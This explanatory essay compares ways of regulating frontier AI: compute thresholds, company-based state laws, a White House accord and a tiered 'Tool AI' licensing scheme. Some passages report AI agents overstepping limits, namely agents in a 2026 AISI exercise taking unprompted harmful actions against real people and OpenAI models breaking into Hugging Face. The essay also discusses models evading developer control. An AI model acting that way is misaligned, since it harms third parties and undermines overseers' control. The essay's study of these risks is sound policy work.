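Both papers also say that outsiders can check the compute figure, but this is the weakest part of the case. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it could confirm a declared total without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the formula, and that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They also want protection for whistleblowers. But they admit that the Act may not give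 regulators access to cloud companies' records.

Regulators still depend on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that no government he examined had an independent technical way to verify declared compute or detect undeclared training runs. Estimates based on public information are a poor substitute. Epoch AI rates its most confident estimates as accurate to within a factor of three and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. An outsider who estimates a model's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could not be sure whether it is above the threshold.

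### Where compute and ability come apart

A compute threshold works only as long as models trained with more compute are more capable. That relationship has weakened in several ways since lawmakers settled on 10²⁵ floating-point operations in 2023.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through cleaner data, better designs and better training methods. Epoch AI tested its own methods by estimating the training compute of several models from their scores on standard tests and comparing the estimates with the known figures. The scores of Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, pointed to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but its training had taken only 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Epoch AI's method is off by a factor of about two on average, so one case is weak evidence, but it shows how easily a model near the threshold can land on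 the wrong side.

Training has also changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning added little compute, at most about 14 per cent for any large model they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, to improve its reasoning. They wrote that they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier, and they now recommend counting all compute that directly changes the finished model's parameters. On this point the lawmakers chose better than their advisers, because the Act's definition had included fine-tuning from the start.

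A harder problem is the compute that a model uses after training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they calculate for longer. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a customer who pays for two hours of calculation than for one who pays for two seconds. This extra compute doesn't count towards the threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU's rules, the former American rules and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them covered compute used at this stage.

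So far, long reasoning has mostly been added to models already trained with a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks o1 and its successor o3 probably both exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, because OpenAI seems to have built them on models that already had. But it believes the cheaper versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, all fell below that threshold.

Distillation is another route to a small but capable model. A developer trains the small model on answers produced by a larger one, called the teacher. The Commission requires the developer to count the compute the teacher used to produce those answers, unless the developer makes them public. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

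Suppose a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates one trillion tokens of private training data. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10²³ operations in total. The developer then trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The student's official total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold, even though training the teacher took nearly four times the threshold. If the developer generated ten times as much data with the teacher and kept only the best tenth, the student's total would rise to almost 10²⁵, still just below the threshold.

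There is a good reason to exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. A student rarely inherits all of its teacher's abilities, so counting the teacher's full training compute toward every student would cover many small and fairly weak models. But the exclusion lets large developers legally sell much of a large model's ability in a student that the presumption does not cover, and the Commission would then have to designate that student individually.

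### A fixed threshold in a growing field

The threshold also becomes outdated as the field grows. Suppose four developers each release one new model a year. In the first year, the largest model takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and each of the others takes a fifth as much as the one ranked above it. All four developers then multiply their training compute by five every year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate for leading language models since 2020. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for any given ability every year, a rate chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

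| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | New models above 10²⁵ | Total above 10²⁵ so far | Compute needed to match a year-one model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 2 | 3 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 6 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 | 10 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |

By the fourth year, ten models have crossed the threshold instead of one, and most of them are far behind the leading model. Yet the presumption does not apply to a model trained on 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the smallest developer releases in the third year, even though it is more capable than one trained on 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year. If efficiency improved faster than the table assumes, the threshold would miss such models sooner.

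The real figures have followed a similar course. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train and could not rule out another 22. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. The list also relies heavily on inference, since Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The largest training run it knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold.

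*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will grow substantially, to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, there would be roughly three to eight models per person. Some of those models will never reach the European market, but such counts usually leave out the many model variants that developers also sell.

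### Raising the threshold

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If regulators want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, they have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, which makes the list of models even longer. If they want to see the newest abilities early, they have to raise it to keep it close to the compute used for the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues note that the Act leaves this choice open. Better defences are also a reason to raise the threshold, because a model that was alarming one year may do little damage once banks and software companies have adapted to it.

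They recommend the second aim. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they would raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP immediately. The AI Office would then review it twice a year with outside experts, considering how many models it covers, what new models can do and how much efficiency has improved. They also describe an alternative in which the threshold is automatically kept at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

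Epoch AI's list gives a rough idea of the effect. Of the 33 models, only two have estimates above 10²⁶ and eight have no estimate, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have caught between two and ten. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the automatic rule would set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. Four models are clearly above that and two are level with it, so the rule would have caught between four and fourteen, depending on those two and the eight without estimates. Either change would have given the AI Office a list short enough to work through.

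A new threshold would bring only temporary relief if it then stayed fixed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 models (cautious) to 80 (aggressive). A US executive order used 10²⁶ as the threshold for reporting duties until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some state laws still use compute thresholds.

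The Commission has not changed the EU threshold, and Ansari still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the figure in force in September 2026. Under the Act, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but there is no timetable or formula for doing so. The legal definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the leading models advance, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may fall under the presumption even though it is no longer among the most advanced. Raising the threshold would spare its provider from having to notify the Commission and rebut the presumption, and officials from having to review the provider's argument.

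A threshold that follows the leaders can also stop covering models that are still dangerous, since a model does not become less dangerous when a rival trains a bigger one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. An ability that only a few supervised companies had in spring can therefore be available for anyone to download by winter, possibly from a developer outside the top 20. The Commission could still designate that model, but it would have to find it first, and it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Tests of dangerous abilities would identify such models more directly, although those tests go out of date too.

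Any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute may pose serious risks, and they would leave specialised models to other laws. This approach is reasonable only if those laws exist.

### Whether the category is still risk-based

The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that the category of models with systemic risk departs from risk-based regulation. The Act's definition of risk supports this objection, because a count of calculations measures neither the probability of harm nor its severity. Suppose one company uses a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP only to summarise its own customers' contracts, while another offers a model trained with half as much compute to anonymous users with no safeguards. Only the first model falls under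 the presumption, although most people would worry more about the second.

Heim and Koessler's account of compute as a first filter supplies a reply. Airports screen every passenger's luggage without supposing that every passenger is dangerous, because the scan decides only which bags somebody opens. In the same way, compute can decide which models deserve a closer look, and the closer look can then decide what the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler say explicitly that compute alone should generally not settle which safeguards a model needs. They would allow precautions based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. (Proposals to cap training compute by law go well beyond this, since they would make the filter itself the limit.)

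The Act follows this design in part. A provider above the compute threshold has to assess the risks of its own model, and its safeguards should be proportionate to them, so two providers with the same compute can end up with different safeguards. But as well as prompting a closer look, crossing the threshold immediately requires the provider to evaluate the model, secure it and report incidents. It can be released from these duties only by persuading the Commission. For a leading company, this burden is modest compared with the cost of training. It is harder to justify for a developer whose model was never among the most advanced but exceeds a threshold that lawmakers chose in 2023. This objection therefore grows stronger each year that the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged.

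## The case for regulating the company that builds the model

Lawmakers who use training compute to decide which models to regulate have to revise the law whenever developers find a new way to train. The group of leading companies changes more slowly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, therefore proposes entity-based rules, which apply to the company rather than the model. Dean Ball, who defended conduct rules against the AI Act's use rules, limits this proposal to "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems.

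### Why the company rather than the model

A rule on testing models before release would not prevent some dangers that come from how a company behaves. For example, a developer might guard a powerful training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

A company's models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly skilled agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two would be dangerous if an employee or intruder connected them. The chance of that depends on the company's security and its rules for internal use.

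Their second argument is that a law about models has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. A duty to disclose risks with each release is unworkable if every minor adjustment counts as a new model, and it misses important changes if few adjustments do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. The company might also have to disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous.

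A trigger based on the company's annual spending also gives the developer no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because its spending is the same whatever its testers find. If duties begin only when a model shows a dangerous ability, the developer does have such a reason.

The paper's main precedent is financial regulation. American law gives many financial institutions different duties depending on their size, and a bank's safe product can suddenly become risky if the bank's processes fail. Medicines rarely become more dangerous because of something the maker does after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users resembles the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick it and its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

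### The proposed trigger

The paper's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending brings a company under the law before it has built anything. The $1 billion threshold is illustrative, and lawmakers could count spending on computing alone. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the five to ten American firms that the paper places at the frontier.

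A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Supporters reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

The paper does not specify what duties these companies should have. The duties could range from regular disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power stations, with options in between such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board. A legislator who accepts the paper's argument would still have to decide, for example, whether to require an annual report or a licence.

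It also leaves much of AI to other rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not consider specialised software, such as programs that process insurance claims or recognise faces. They note that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already crimes, and accept that some misuse may need new laws. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) gives these other areas more weight, arguing that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone.

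### Three state laws

Ball and Ramakrishnan call it a sensible intermediate step to regulate a whole company once it trains one very large model. Three American states have since adopted something close to this design. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use training compute to identify frontier developers, then revenue to determine which of them have the full set of duties.

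The California entries below follow the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the start date from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The New York entries follow the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes Illinois's definitions and enforcement as nearly identical to those of the other two states. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the documents Illinois requires, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the reporting deadline. The Illinois start date comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the date of the first audits comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises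 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Nearly identical definition |
| Revenue trigger for the full duties | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Nearly identical definition |
| Documents for the public | A safety framework, reviewed yearly, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same two documents |
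| Documents for the state | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement at least every two years | Regular summaries of the same kind |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 72 hours |
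| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Nearly identical enforcement |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

The framework is the company's description of how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable but also rewards vague ones. A company that promises only to "consider" outside testing can hardly be in breach. The fines are also small. A company with $10 billion in revenue risks $1 million per violation in California, compared with a maximum of $300 million, or 3 per cent of revenue, in the EU.

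Frontier developers with less revenue have fewer duties in California and New York. They must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers, so neither state's attorney general can use them to fine a smaller one.

New York's law comes closest to financial supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, and the large developers will share the cost. Privately held companies must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. The office can also make rules, including further reporting requirements. But the final text dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. California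 kept whistleblower protections for employees who work on the most serious risks.

### Choosing what to measure

SB 53 grew out of the failure of SB 1047. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compare possible threshold measures, such as training compute and a model's number of users. They call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing a measure to suit it. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

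SB 53 adds practical tests. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the calculation is and whether outsiders can check it. No measure does well on every test:

- Training compute is predictable, but outsiders can rarely check it.
- Revenue is simple and appears in a company's accounts, but it says little about danger.
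- A company plans its research spending in advance, and auditors can examine it, but somebody has to separate general-purpose AI from other research.
- The number of users is hard to predict, and it suits a rule about harm from widespread use better than one about weapons, where a single user is enough.

The department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions, so the 10²⁶ figure could become outdated in the same way as the EU's. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

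### Which harms count as catastrophic

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same terms. The developer's model must foreseeably threaten to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
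- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The laws exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and they do not count a fall in share prices as damage.

Most abuse of individuals is far too small to reach the limit. A scam service may take millions of euros a year, but it does so in thousands of separate incidents. A fake sexual image of a classmate also falls far short of the limit, even if it devastates the victim.

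The definition also treats tools and agents differently. It covers an attack in which criminals release an agent onto a power network and it does $2 billion of damage without supervision. It appears not to cover a hacker who does the same damage by directing the same model step by step, because a human was supervising. Prosecutors can still charge the hacker, but the developer does not have to address the risk in its framework beforehand. Biological weapons have no such gap, since expert-level help is enough to meet the definition.

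SB 53's duty to report incidents also has gaps. The theft of a frontier model's parameters counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The law was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report such a break-in to California. A break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

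### The laws in practice

The public has little evidence so far on whether SB 53 works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first annual summary of them is not due until January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review led by Scott Singer, presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and public bodies check the claims. According to the review, the results will depend on which companies are covered, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research.

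The reviewers already knew the approach. Singer was a lead writer of the California expert report, which first proposed "trust but verify". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, also helped write the review and now works at Anthropic. Ball advised on the review and has since joined OpenAI. Their criticisms still deserve attention because they come from people with reasons to defend the law.

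John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and sees value in holding developers to their safety commitments.

The main complaint is that nobody has to check those commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's annual audits address this directly. However, in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) compares the danger of private testing to the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities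 and many poor securities received top grades. Audits could fail in the same way if developers choose and pay lenient auditors. Lorica would prefer testers with independent standards, like the laboratories that test electrical products for safety.

California has moved more cautiously. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates state-approved auditors and another that will require auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to recommend whether to adopt mandatory verification, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown powers and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, his office announced its next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

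### The White House accord

The federal government has also turned to the companies, but without a statute. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Common minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors will use, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

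The accord avoids the problem of thresholds because it applies only to the companies that signed it, but this also means it places no duties on companies that stay out. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the voluntary commitments as a path towards self-regulation but thinks they leave other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. State law may provide some enforcement, since a company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments could break California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

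Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering a more permanent arrangement, a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers.

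### Four difficult cases

A small firm with a dangerous model is the hardest case for this view. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion and spends it all on training before it has anything to sell. Because it has no revenue, California and New York would give it only the shorter list of duties, with no fines under the new laws. The $1 billion spending trigger would cover it fully, so spending is the better measure for young companies. But neither measure would cover a firm of 30 people that spends $5 million copying a larger model's abilities and produces a model that can help people make a virus more dangerous.

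California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to pass further laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still create dangers of their own, so a company-based rule would remain necessary even if it were no longer enough. If only a few smaller firms had the dangerous ability, a second company-based rule might cover them. If the ability spread further, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer". Restrictions on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier AI.

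The objection that regulating companies would burden large firms with harmless models is easier to answer. A carmaker that spends $3 billion on driving software would probably not meet the spending trigger, because the sample law counts only research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The state laws don't cover a bank that adapts another company's model unless the bank's own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains an enormous general-purpose model and gets a mediocre result would still have to test the model and report, but outsiders can't be confident that it is harmless unless somebody has checked. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but it would be much harder to justify making such a company wait for a licence.

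Open-weight releases weaken the comparison with banks. Once people have downloaded a model, it resembles the medicine that has left the factory, since the developer can no longer monitor or correct it. The state laws treat publishing a model's parameters as deployment, so a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release. The argument for a company-based rule is that a company decides whether to release the model, and this is the last decision a regulator can influence. But a firm that later removes the model's safeguards will seldom use enough compute to count as a frontier developer, and the original developer may never learn of the modified model.

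Regulators can reach foreign developers that want American customers. New York's law covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard among the three states, which could extend the rules well beyond those states. A company with no American staff, assets or sales has less reason to comply. If it posts an open-weight model online, New York may be entitled to a penalty but have no practical way to collect it, and people in the state could still download the model.

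## The case for keeping AI a tool

Rules on uses, training compute or companies mostly let developers build whatever AI they like, as long as they meet certain duties. The fourth view is that the law should limit developers to building AI that people can always direct. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes a licensing scheme based on this view. It argues that companies are racing to build AI that replaces people, that nobody knows how to control such AI, and that tools designed for specific problems could deliver almost all of the promised benefits. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Institute, argues for a similar scheme at greater length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which he presents as his own opinion.

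### Three traits and five tiers

The Institute classifies AI systems by three traits:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but self-driving cars and image generators do not.
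- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's o3 qualifies, but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong traits determines the tier, except that anything above a compute cap goes into tier 4.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Duty before training | Duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|
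| 0 | No strong trait | None | None |
| 1 | One strong trait | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Two strong traits | Register with the national authority | Get approval for an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 3 | All three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Get certification of a formal proof that the system is secure, controllable and robust to malicious use, with an off-switch that nobody can remove |
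| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

For release, the developer has to satisfy the authorities in every country where people can use the system.

The Institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in tier 1. AlphaFold beats any human at that one task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, is also in tier 1 because it could attempt almost any writing task but made many mistakes and reasoned poorly. The Institute puts o3 in tier 2 because it is as general as GPT-3 and can also answer PhD-level science questions.

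The Institute defines Tool AI by how reliably people can control it, so the term can include software that acts without waiting for instructions. A self-driving car can be Tool AI, and so could a system with all three traits if somebody proved that it was controllable. A chatbot is not Tool AI if its developer cannot show that its risk is below the limit.

The number of traits is only a rough guide to danger. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, counts as both general and intelligent. That puts it in at least the same tier as o3, though a games program seems unlikely to do major harm. An image generator that makes convincing fake nudes is neither general nor autonomous, so it would be in tier 1 at most. Aguirre accepts that some uses need a higher tier than their traits alone would give them, and gives the example of an expert virology system that is narrow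 and passive.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Anthropic's Mythos 5 (2026) would be in tier 2 if Anthropic offered it only as a chatbot that answers questions and then stops. It is general and more capable than o3, but someone else would have to act on its answers. Anthropic would have to register it before training and then persuade each national authority that the risk of major harm was below the limit.

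The same model moves to tier 3 when somebody gives it a goal, a computer and an internet connection. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it this way in a July 2026 exercise, where agents worked on a cybersecurity challenge unsupervised, over many steps. In tier 3, Anthropic would have needed approval for a safety plan before training the model and a mathematical proof before releasing it.

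In practice, the move from tier 2 to tier 3 would ban today's agents. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. The Institute hopes that AI will soon write verifiable code, with proofs, to replace unverifiable neural networks. Someone would still have to state mathematically what each proof should show. That may be possible for "the system stops when the operator presses the switch", but it is much harder for "the system does not help fraudsters", because the same invoice can be honest or fraudulent depending on facts outside the program. Aguirre's own version of tier 3 is less strict and requires a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below the limit.

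Tier 3 requires approval before training, but the scheme has no procedure for cases where another firm turns the model into an agent a year after training ends.

The AISI exercise supports treating agents differently. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs without being told to. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it found no resulting real-world harm. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that the models' failure to respect limits had contributed to the incident, and warned that this matters more as people leave AI to work unsupervised on long tasks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulations and found similar problems in other companies' models.

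A chatbot with the same tendencies might have suggested a deception, but a person would have had to carry it out. The exercise shows that an agent can cause harm that no user intended and that rules against misuse therefore do not cover. It was a single exercise under permissive conditions, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

### A standard fixed to human experts

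The test for strong intelligence compares a system with human experts, whereas the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A model that matches experts therefore stays in its tier even as other models improve. The test also covers a small model that reaches expert level with little training compute, which a compute threshold would miss.

But the test stops distinguishing between leading models once most of them have passed it. GPT-4 failed it in 2023, and o3 passed it less than two years later. Nearly all leading chatbots since then would be in tier 2, and nearly all leading agents in tier 3. A model that only just matches a good chemist gets the same score as one that outperforms every chemist, and the only further limit is the compute cap. Tests for expert level also go out of date quickly.

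The duties would remain effective longer than the classification. Suppose a regulator limits the chance of major harm to one in 10,000 per year. If a new model makes such harm more likely, its developer has to add safeguards to stay below that limit, even when every model is in the same tier.

A credible estimate of the risk is hard to produce. The Institute draws a comparison with American nuclear power stations, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is less than one in a million. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. The risk from a chatbot depends on what millions of people ask it and what they do with the answers, which nobody can yet estimate reliably. A strict regulator might therefore approve nothing in tier 2, while a lenient one would falsely reassure the public.

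### Aguirre's case against building AGI

Aguirre uses "AGI", usually short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three. A system with only two of the traits still needs people. For example, an expert chatbot needs somebody to act on its advice, and a self-driving car cannot run the taxi company. A system with all three could replace people entirely, and companies would have a strong financial reason to make that replacement.

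Aguirre's argument about control starts with a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than she does, so she can approve only a tiny part of their work. He thinks that highly superhuman AI would also be too complex for her to understand, and that its uncontrollability "approaches a mathematical fact". He admits that the formal results behind this claim are less thorough than those in pure mathematics.

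He also concedes that AGI at roughly human level might be manageable, since society manages many clever and independent people. He worries that competition and AI's ability to improve itself would then push AI well beyond that level. His case for stopping before AGI therefore depends on governments being unable to stop development just after it. That is plausible, since companies would by then already have the systems and be earning money from them.

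Aguirre thinks people would give up little by waiting to build AGI. Biologists with powerful tools could still develop new medicines, and humanity could build AGI later if somebody found a safe way. He calls slower medical progress "a real cost". It would mainly harm people who are already ill, some of whom would not live to benefit from the delay.

Aguirre accepts that AI tools can cause harm. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of one of his chapters, compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. It lists scams, fake sexual images, help with chemical weapons and manipulative advertising among the dangers that would remain if AI were kept a tool. Aguirre would deal with these through other laws, including limits on AI that impersonates people and on the public release of powerful models whose safeguards users can remove. The case for Tool AI is mainly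 about keeping control of AI and adds little to protecting individuals from abuse.

### Liability that rises with the three traits

A licensing system takes years to set up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Under the fault-based rules that usually apply in the United States, a hospital that lost money because a runaway agent sent an email that no person wrote, read or approved would have to show that somebody had been careless. Aguirre would impose strict liability on systems with all three traits, so the hospital would only have to show that the agent caused the loss. Liability would also be joint and several, so the hospital could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and they would divide the bill among themselves.

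Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also order a company to stop dangerous work.

A developer could move from strict back to fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was guaranteed to be safe and controllable. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million a year by selling its model as an agent instead of a chatbot, but the agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Under fault-based liability, if victims could prove carelessness in only one case in five, the company would expect to pay $20 million a year in damages, so it would sell the agent. Strict liability would raise the expected bill to $100 million, making the chatbot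 more profitable.

This incentive fails if the company cannot pay. A company worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, which brings its expected bill back down to $20 million. Personal liability would help only if prosecutors or victims could prove serious misconduct. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm and wants to use licensing instead.

The proposal also has a large gap. Developers could avoid strict liability by keeping a model's compute below a threshold. This threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps, but it could still be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP for training. A threshold that high would have exempted most of the large models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, including any that companies ran as agents.

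### How far a compute cap could work

The tier 4 caps are a backstop, because compute is easier to measure without dispute than intelligence or autonomy. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that no model had yet been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 reached about half that amount a few months later. At the fivefold yearly growth described earlier, a training run would have crossed the cap about five months after that.

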